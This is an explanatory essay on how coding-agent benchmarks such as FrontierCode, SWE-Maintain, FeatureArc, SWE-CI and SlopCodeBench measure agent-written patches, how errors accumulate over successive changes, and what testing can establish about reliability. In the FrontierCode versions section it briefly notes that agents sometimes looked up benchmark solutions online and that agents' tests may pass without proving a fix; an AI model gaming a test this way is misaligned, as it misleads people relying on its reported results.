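METR's method requires a maintainer to judge every patch, so it is slow to repeat for each new model. FrontierCode is designed to capture the maintainers' judgement in advance, as a list of criteria that software can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent also gets the project's general rules on testing and style.

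The criteria use several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests check the behaviour. If a valid solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to it. This is meant to prevent false fails like the one in Pylint.
- Commands check that the project still builds and that nothing else has broken.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked.
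- Scope limits set which files the agent may change and how large the patch may be.
- A language model reads the patch and judges qualities such as readability against written instructions.

The maintainer marks criteria that would stop a merge as blockers. These include correctness but can also include others, such as performance or scope. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets, including quality criteria that would not stop a merge.

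Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Two attempts fail a blocker, and the other three earn 100%, 80% and 80% of the weight. The pass rate is 60%, but the score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 + 0)/5, or 52%. The score cannot exceed the pass rate, so people who read a FrontierCode score as the share of mergeable patches underestimate how often the agent cleared every blocker.

### A patch that works but fails

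One task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The program prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to create one function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for all of them. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. The difficulty is in warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

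```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write warnings to a file, the maintainer's version will send the whole message there, while the agent's version will send only the first line and print the rest on the screen. The criterion is a blocker, so the agent's patch scores zero.

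### Scores and versions

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. GPT-5.5 came second on the 50 hardest with 6.3%. The table shows scores that Cognition published in October for two newer versions of the benchmark.

| Model | Version 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
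| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

The rise from 34.3% to 54.6% in about four months probably reflects mostly real progress, but the benchmark version changed in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution on the internet. Version 2.0 differs much more, with 55% more projects, 43% more blocking criteria, and reference solutions that change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. A FrontierCode score, such as the 29.3% that The Decoder reported for Claude Fable 5, is hard to interpret without the version and the set of tasks.

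Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and its own models. It used the FrontierCode 1.1 score to promote SWE-2 as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. It also keeps the tasks private, which guards against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. In its favour, it published version 2.0 results in which SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models listed.

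Cognition's post is unclear about how accurately FrontierCode grades patches. Near the top, Lu and colleagues state that its false pass rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Further down, they state that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false passes and false fails. The two claims differ a lot in practice. With the error rates Datacurve estimated for SWE-bench Pro, an 81% cut in false passes alone would leave 1.6% of wrong patches accepted and 24% of correct ones rejected. Cutting both rates by 81% would leave 1.6% of wrong patches accepted and 4.6% of correct ones rejected.

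FrontierCode also has no human baseline like METR's 68%. In 60% of the original tasks and 80% of those in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found faults in the merged code. In one case, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability there. Some human changes that maintainers accepted would therefore probably fail FrontierCode, so its scores do not measure how far agents are from ordinary human work.

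### How maintainers decide in practice

METR and Cognition both use a careful maintainer's approval as their standard, but everyday merge decisions also depend on more than the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that attributes of the submitter were the dominant factor in whether a project merged a change, for both humans and agents. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers close a pull request just because it looks AI-made or because they oppose AI contributions on principle. Most of the closed requests it studied had no comment or review.

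In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if it was written by AI rather than a human, even when both versions had passed the automatic checks. This was true of all eight types of change in the survey. For refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. This caution may be reasonable, but it means raw merge rates on GitHub partly measure attitudes to AI. METR's blinding removes much of this effect, though maintainers can sometimes guess from the style that an AI wrote a patch.

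Maintainers also merge changes that do not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 made no significant difference or made the program slower. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code. FrontierCode's check of the agent's own tests is designed to catch this problem.

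Projects do not always enforce quality standards. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring pull requests it studied. Many of the merged requests introduced new code analyser warnings, often while removing old ones. Projects' usual human review is thus less strict than the review in METR's study or the criteria in FrontierCode. A company deciding whether to drop review should compare unreviewed code with code that has passed its own usual review.

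### Whether failing review matters if nobody reads the code

People who plan to release code unread can object that much of this is irrelevant to them, because clear names, short patches and familiar conventions help human readers, and no one will read their code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built for internal use with no hand-written code. The codebase reached about a million lines in five months. People may review changes but do not have to, and agents often merge their own work. Lopopolo accepts that the code does not always match human taste, but considers it good enough if it is "correct, maintainable, and legible to future agent runs".

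METR raised a similar possibility in 2025, that standards for documentation, formatting and code quality might matter less when AI systems do the programming. It thought this somewhat unlikely because those standards seem useful to any project as it grows.

The objection is strong for rejections that are purely about style. If a maintainer rejects a patch for its verbose comments but the program does what its users need, the comments do little harm to an owner who never reads the code. Someone who cites METR's results against unsupervised production should therefore not count every rejected patch as a failure.

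But the objection does not apply to code rejected for wrong behaviour or for breaking other code. Users get the wrong result whether or not anyone reads the source, and without a reader there is one fewer chance to catch the fault before release. Some criteria that sound like matters of quality also affect whether the program works. FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a related part. An agent that fixes only the reported part leaves users with a broken program, even if its patch is tidy.

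The warning-log patch is harder to classify. The program works today, and the patch will cause a problem only if someone later changes LOG_WARNING without noticing the lines that bypass it. An agent could make that mistake as easily as a person. FrontierCode gives this patch the same zero as one that doesn't work, so a low score alone does not show how many of the failures would matter to an owner who never reads the code.

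The dispute then depends partly on whether untidy code makes agents perform worse. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with six pairs of projects. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one was much messier. Over 660 runs on 33 tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the hidden tests about equally often in both versions. In the cleaner versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser they used to measure cleanliness, so the lack of an effect on the pass rate does not favour their employer.

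*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) suggests the same for strong agents. When medium-sized models refactored code, they broke it significantly less often if it was already easy for humans to maintain, but Claude Code showed no significant difference. Both studies looked at single changes. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), agents built on earlier work and did worse when an agent had written it than when a human had.

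By Lopopolo's own account, the team still had to work to maintain code quality. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the project, including bad ones, and the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents find and fix violations. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how coherent the design of such a system will remain over years.

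## What happens when agents build on their own earlier changes

SWE-bench and most of its successors start every task from the developers' code, so a wrong patch affects only the task it was written for. In unsupervised production, a wrong patch stays in the program, and the next change builds on it. Supervised work is closer to the benchmarks in this respect, because a reviewer who rejects a bad patch keeps it out of the code that later work starts from.

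A score from separate tasks doesn't measure how many of an agent's mistakes remain after a series of changes, or whether its earlier work makes the next change harder. It also doesn't distinguish whether any added difficulty comes from undetected errors or badly organised code, which call for different remedies.

### How errors add up when nothing catches them

If each change is correct with probability p, and nobody finds or repairs the faulty ones, the chance that n changes in a row are all correct is pⁿ. With p = 0.95, this is 60% after 10 changes, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. If checks stopped four out of five faulty changes, only 1% of changes would add a fault, and the chance of having no faults after 20 changes would be 82%.

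The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a fault in one change doesn't affect the chance of a fault in the next. (The average number of faulty changes, one in 20 here, doesn't depend on that assumption.) Errors are probably not independent, since an agent that starts from faulty code may be more likely to fail again. To test this, researchers have to give the same agent the same task with different starting code.

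### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built for this comparison. It has 100 episodes, each a series of three changes from the history of one of 50 Python projects. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file. Most of the second and third changes extend, modify or depend on something from an earlier change in the episode.

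1. The agent receives the first task and the project's original code.
2. It attempts the second and third tasks twice, in separate runs. One run starts from the developers' code for all the earlier tasks, and the other starts from the code the agent itself left behind. The instructions, model and hidden tests are the same, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier tasks.
3. The grader records whether the new task's tests pass and whether the tests of all earlier tasks pass too.

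Pan and colleagues first applied the developers' patches in order and checked that the earlier tests kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's work therefore caused the failure, not a conflict between the tasks.

The experiment covered five systems, including OpenHands and Claude Code, each with the models GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. It compared 1,996 pairs of runs, in which one run built on the developers' code and the other on the agent's own earlier changes. The agents solved about 46% of the later tasks from the developers' code and 40% from their own, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Differences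 between the runs don't explain the gap, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the runs that later built on the agent's own changes did 1.8 points better.

The success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6% when all earlier tests also had to pass. Even the best combination kept everything working through all three tasks in only 24% of episodes.

In one example, Claude Code worked on unidiff, a library that reads patch files. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from text. Claude Code split the text into lines, which dropped the line endings, so its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. When the agent started from the developers' code, it treated the text as an open file and passed. When it started from its own code, it found and reused its line-splitting method and failed for the same reason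 as before.

### Undetected errors or poor structure

To separate the two possible causes, Pan and colleagues divided the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed all the earlier tests. The middle columns of the table show how often the new task's tests and all earlier tests passed at the end. The last column compares success on the new task alone.

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
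|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

Two thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests, and those cases account for the whole net loss. When the inherited code passed, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers'. The last row excludes cases in which an earlier change had already completed the next task, along with a few that Pan and colleagues could not check. In the remaining cases, agents' success rate was 2.7 points higher when they started from their own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1, so a large hidden disadvantage is unlikely.

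The 1.9% looks worse than it is, because an agent can do the new task perfectly and still fail for not repairing an old fault that nobody had mentioned and that only hidden tests reveal. The 7.6-point loss on the new task is better evidence that old faults interfere with new work.

Not all of the inherited failures are hidden bugs. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, which a company would probably notice. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched interfaces. The tests may have wrongly failed some of those, because half of the instructions are 24 words or shorter and some tests expect the developers' interfaces. In 38%, the code ran but behaved wrongly. When agents started from such code, their success rate on new tasks was 4.4 percentage points lower than when they started from the developers' code, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.7. That is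 probably the best estimate of how much an undetected error lowers success on the next task.

Pan and colleagues conclude that agents burden later agents mainly by leaving failing tests, and hardly at all by making the code harder to maintain. They recommend rerunning the tests of all earlier tasks after every change, and think that reviewing agents' code for style does little to help later maintenance. If they are right, that strengthens the case for tolerating untidy code that only agents will work on.

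The evidence supports this for short series of small changes. By the third task, a project contains at most two changes by the agent, and humans wrote the rest. Poor structure might take dozens of changes to cause trouble. The 619 pairs are also easier than average, because the agent had done its earlier work correctly in all of them. The comparison is still fair, since both runs use the same tasks, but the result may not hold for harder work.

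Code that passes all the earlier tests can also contain errors that those tests did not expose. In another episode, an agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function xrange. The developers defined a replacement for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. The project later added code that called xrange, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version because it had no module-wide replacement.

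Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, and the ten combinations solved between 11% and 53% of the first tasks. A stronger agent would leave fewer faults, so it would start from broken code less often and its total loss should be smaller.

### Longer series and stronger agents

Stronger agents' performance still drops a lot when the changes are larger. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features from real projects in four programming languages. Each feature grows in 2 to 10 stages, with a median of 426 changed source lines per stage. The agent works in one continuous session and receives the next specification whether or not its last stage passed the hidden tests. No one tells the agent when a stage fails, which makes the set-up close to unsupervised production.

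On average, the agents passed 62.7% of first stages but delivered only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and delivering 49.3% of whole features. Agents completed 44.4% of two-stage features and 1.5% of those with five or more stages. *Agentic Software* (2026) reports a similar drop on another benchmark, EvoClaw, from success rates of over 80% on separate tasks to at most 38% in continuous development.

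These results also show that errors are not independent. Agents passed the tests for the next stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. Some features are harder than others, but the gap remained when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared different agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%). It also appeared for each agent separately. Unlike SWE-Maintain, neither comparison holds both the agent and the task constant, so part of the gap may reflect differences in skill or difficulty.

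The simple formula assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, more series stay entirely clean at the same average error rate, and those that go wrong collect more faults. Once a FeatureArc run had failed a stage, it failed an average of 85% of its remaining stages. Of 525 runs with at least one failed stage, 14 ended with a working feature. But among runs with a clean record, the success rate at the next stage did not fall as the feature grew. In SWE-Maintain, too, a longer history did little harm as long as it contained no failures.

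Agents rarely repaired their earlier errors because they rarely noticed them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent showed no sign of having found it. In the 50 stages where it did notice, it repaired the error 34 times. Language models labelled the stages from the agents' logs, but a human reader agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled stages. The agents' own tests were little help. Of the 713 stages that came after a failed stage and ended with the agent's last test run passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

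### Regressions over successive changes

An agent can also finish every requested feature but break something that used to work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens over a long series of edits. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project and ends at a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 recorded changes later. According to the dataset's page (Skylenage, *SWE-CI*), the 233 days are project history, not the experiment's running time.

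Two agents, usually based on the same model, try to close the gap in up to 20 rounds. An "architect" reads the reports of failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A "programmer" then changes the code to meet them. The grading program reruns the tests and returns the new failures to the architect.

Progress after each round depends on the number of tests that pass. If n₀ tests passed at the start, n* pass in the developers' final version and n pass now, the score is

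a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and a = (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise.

If 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass in the final version, a program that passes 130 scores 0.6 and one that passes 90 scores −0.1. The overall measure, EvoScore, averages these scores over the rounds and can give later rounds more weight, so that an agent gains little from early progress if it then gets stuck.

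Chen, Xu and colleagues measured regressions by the share of tasks in which no previously passing test ever failed. Most of the 20 models achieved this on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so on more than half. Within each company, newer models always had a higher EvoScore than older ones. The tests date from early 2026, so today's leading models would probably do better.

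The measure is strict. A test that fails in round 3 counts as a regression even if it passes again in round 4, and Skylenage notes that models may recover in this way. The rules also forbid the programmer to run any tests, so it can't discover a regression before handing over its work. A company with ordinary automatic checks would block many of these changes. The results are better evidence of how often agents break code than of how much broken code would reach users.

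Chen, Xu and colleagues also write that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the rounds go on. The evidence for this is weak. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, which is close to what chance would produce without a trend.

### How the structure of agent-written programs changes

In SWE-Maintain, FeatureArc and SWE-CI, agents work on projects that people designed. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start from an empty folder, so they make every design decision themselves. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and extends its own program without seeing the tests or its earlier conversation.

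In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code. The first version handles only Python and plain text patterns. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must recognise the structure of the code, the fourth adds selection rules and automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python directly into the search function will have to rewrite much of that function later.

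Besides correctness, Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, which has a mass of 200, and ten functions of 25 lines with complexity 4, which have a mass of 20 each. Its erosion is 0.5, because the one function above the threshold has 200 of the total mass of 400.

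Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared logic into a function of its own.

The table shows selected scores from Snorkel AI's public *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard as of November 2026. "All tests" includes tests from earlier checkpoints, and "new tests" excludes them. The last row gives the average for the latest versions of 473 human-written Python projects, which Orlanski and colleagues measured in the same way.

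| Model | All tests pass | New tests pass | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, very high effort | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
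| Human-written projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra passed the new tests at 62 of the 196 checkpoints, but everything from earlier checkpoints also worked at only 32 of those. The scores are low partly because grading is strict. One failed test fails a checkpoint, and the hidden tests cover cases that the agent has to infer. Like FrontierCode, the benchmark has no human baseline.

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project, so excess verbosity is no longer universal among agents. Erosion is still well above the human average for all the models in the table. It also grew more slowly in the human projects, typically by 0.005 between sampled versions, compared with 0.026 per checkpoint for the agents. That comparison is loose, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, and most of the human projects were already large.

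Asking for cleaner code improves its initial quality, but across the models tested, it mostly did not stop quality from declining from one checkpoint to the next. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which the model passed all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Where the results agree and conflict

SWE-Maintain, SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench all show that success on a single task overstates how well an agent can build on its own earlier changes. In SWE-Maintain and SlopCodeBench, many agents did the new work correctly while something from an earlier step remained broken. Because the three benchmarks used different tasks and models, the problem is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them.

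The three studies appear to disagree about structure. Orlanski and colleagues found clear decay, and Chen, Xu and colleagues found that successful solutions from all 20 models scored worse than the developers' on a maintainability index. Yet Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage in building on agent-written code that passed its tests. These results are compatible if decay of this degree rarely makes the next change fail. SlopCodeBench's data support that explanation, because a program's erosion has almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Erosion correlates weakly with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167), so eroded code may be slightly more expensive to extend. None of the three studies follows a program through hundreds of changes, where small extra costs could grow into failures.

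Findings on code length also conflict, though to a lesser degree. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that agents change fewer lines than human developers for the same result, while Orlanski and colleagues found agents' code more than twice as verbose as human code. The setting may explain the difference. An agent in an existing project can reuse human-written code and make the smallest edit that passes, but an agent starting from scratch has to write everything itself.

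The studies also report very different regression rates. In SWE-CI, most models broke a working test at some point in more than three quarters of the tasks. In FeatureArc, only 3.3% of the runs that delivered a working feature had broken older behaviour at the end. The SWE-CI figure includes temporary breaks, and its agents could not run tests. The FeatureArc figure covers only the final state of successful runs, by newer agents that could test their work. Temporary breaks still matter to an owner who releases the program after every change, because users meet them until the agent repairs them.

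On present evidence, undetected errors are the greater danger in a short series of unsupervised changes. A company can limit them by keeping the tests for every earlier task and running them all after each change. This works only as well as the tests do, and in SWE-Maintain the tests that separated sound starting points from broken ones were hidden from the agents. About two thirds of those tests came from the projects' own developers. A company whose agents write all the tests may not know whether its starting point is sound.

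Long unsupervised development is possible when good checks exist. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026) describes Genesis, a system that built a C compiler of 219,676 lines in 1,019 agent sessions over 123.4 hours. Each session passed on its code and a set of executable checks that the next session could use to test its changes. A C compiler is an unusually favourable case because, unlike most business software, it has a published standard to follow and existing compilers that provide correct answers for comparison.

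## From test suites to real operating conditions

Code can pass its tests through a long series of changes and still fail when people use it. A benchmark score counts solved tasks and doesn't measure reliability, which depends on how often a solution fails in use after release. Two programs can each count as one solved task even if one fails once in a million uses and the other once in 50.

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) describes reliability as the probability that a system will provide the required service without failure in future use under stated conditions. To estimate this probability from a test result, a tester has to know how people will use the program.

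### The operational profile

Software does not wear out, so a program with a fault fails every time it receives the same triggering input in the same internal state, and otherwise it works. Its failures look random only because nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger faults or which inputs users will send.

Engineers describe use with an operational profile: the inputs and conditions a program meets in use, with how often each occurs. Let P(x) be the share of uses that involve input x, and let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it works. The probability that the next use fails is then

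p = sum of P(x) × F(x) over all inputs x

A program's failure rate, p, is the share of its use that falls on inputs it gets wrong. Suppose an online shop's program mishandles every refund and does everything else correctly. If one request in 1,000 is a refund, p is 0.1% for the shop as a whole. For an employee who spends half of each day on refunds, p is about 50%, even though the code and test results are the same. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this point about operating systems, whose reliability varies greatly from one site to another.

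The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten in the same period.

Finding a fault doesn't show how often it will cause failures in use. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that mostly receives small numbers. Its fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, so it can affect up to 0.57% of uses, the share of traffic those inputs make up. If all numbers from 1 to 100 were equally common, the same fault could affect up to 51% of uses.

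### How many passing tests support a claim

Suppose a tester picks n inputs at random from the operational profile, runs them independently, judges every result correctly and sees no failures. The tester can then calculate the failure probability that these results support.

1. If the program fails with probability p per use, it passes one test with probability 1 − p.
2. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
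3. If (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, a program that fails with probability p or more would get through all the tests at most one time in 20. The tester can then claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p.
4. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 uses, p is 0.001 and the formula gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. Twenty tests without a failure support only a claim that p is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A program that fails one use in eight would still have a 7% chance of passing all 20.

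The table gives more values. The last column shows how many failures a day a service with 10,000 daily uses could have without contradicting the test results at this level of confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Supported failure probability | Possible failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 52 | 5.6% | 560 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 95% means the procedure would wrongly approve a program at the limit at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this particular program meets the limit, which also depends on how good such programs usually are.

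A tester who plans to allow one failure needs more tests, about 4,700, to support the same 0.1% claim. If a developer repairs the fault instead, the earlier tests were run on a different program from the one that goes into service. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time again. An agent that releases several changes a day would have to restart the test count after each change, unless someone can show that the earlier evidence still holds.

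### Why benchmark tests support less than this

The median SWE-bench task has 52 tests, which are not a random sample of real use. If they were, passing them all would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 5.6%. Because they are not, passing them does not establish even that bound.

Developers choose the tests by hand to check particular behaviour, so the share of tests on a feature has no known relation to how often people use it. The shop's program fails 5% of its tests if one of the 20 covers refunds, and 0% if none does. Neither figure matches the 0.1% of requests that fail in use, or the employee's 50%.

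The tests are not independent either. Several often call the same function with similar inputs, so once one passes, the others add little evidence. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. In the extreme case, running the same test 3,000 times on a program that always behaves the same way gives no more evidence than running it once.

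The calculation also assumes that every test verdict is correct, and the audits of SWE-bench found many incorrect ones. If a checker detects only half of all failures, 2,995 passing tests support a failure probability of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

Hand-picked tests are still useful. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults and so favours difficult or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates real use to estimate how often the program will fail. A well-chosen test is often better than a random one at finding faults. A thousand random requests to the shop would have a 37% chance of including no refunds, while a developer who thinks of refunds needs only one test to expose the fault.

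Difficult tests can also make a program look less reliable than it is. A failed hidden test proves that a fault exists, but users might meet that fault daily or almost never. Pass rates, whether high or low, therefore don't measure how often a program will fail in service. Zhao notes that testers can correct for an excess of hard cases by weighting each result according to how often that case occurs in use, but they need the operational profile.

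A benchmark score might still count as a track record, since an agent that has solved hundreds of tasks has shown something about how it works. Littlewood and Strigini analyse arguments of this kind. If a development method has succeeded in all of its n projects, and an observer starts with no other knowledge, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 92% after 10 successes and 99.8% after 500.

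For coding agents, the main problem is now the relevance of past tasks rather than their number. The calculation assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. It also assumes that "success" means the same thing throughout. On a benchmark, success means passing the tests, so a perfect record would support a prediction that the agent's next patch will pass similar tests, but not a prediction of any particular failure rate once people use it.

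### How far testing can go

Two papers from the early 1990s set out the limits of testing for software on which lives depend. Aircraft makers had to meet requirements such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone could infer from running a program for t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer with no other knowledge, and a failure rate that stays constant, the chance of running another t hours without a failure is

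t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To reach a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years.

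Repairing faults during testing helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, 98% of inputs failed after one bug was removed and 0.26% after three were removed, but removing three more only lowered the rate to 0.08%. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

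These results do not rule out useful testing of ordinary business software, whose reliability requirements are much lower. An internal reporting tool may be acceptable if it fails once in 1,000 uses, and a computer can often run 2,995 requests in minutes. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that accurate predictions were often possible for modest reliability goals, and cited industrial experience in which predictions from tests proved accurate in later use.

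In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that their basic message was still valid after 20 years. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether testers could trust the test software and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is right. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical.

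The oracle is probably the tighter constraint for AI-written code too. An agent can easily produce thousands of realistic requests, but testing also requires the correct response to each one. When a change is not supposed to alter behaviour, the old version's responses can be used, but a new feature has no old version. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it may base both the code and the expected results on the same misunderstanding, and all 2,995 tests would then pass even though the code is wrong.

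Mathematical analysis can reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar's tool DiSE analyses whole groups of inputs where it can and samples the rest. For the safety monitor, one calculation shows that every input below 50 is safe, so 99.43% of the traffic needs no tests. DiSE then samples only the remaining inputs, where each run gives about 176 times as much information as a run on ordinary traffic. On programs whose failures are rare and concentrated like this, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

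So far, DiSE handles deterministic programs with integer inputs. It also assumes that the inputs vary independently and that someone has supplied their frequencies. Few web applications meet these conditions. Even a full formal proof covers only a description of the program and its environment, and that description may not match the real ones.

### Operational profiles for AI systems

Zhao applies the same ideas to services that run on language models and argues that their reliability has to be assessed for particular users. One example comes from HIP-LLM, a method for estimating a model's reliability from its results on different kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed its estimated reliability.

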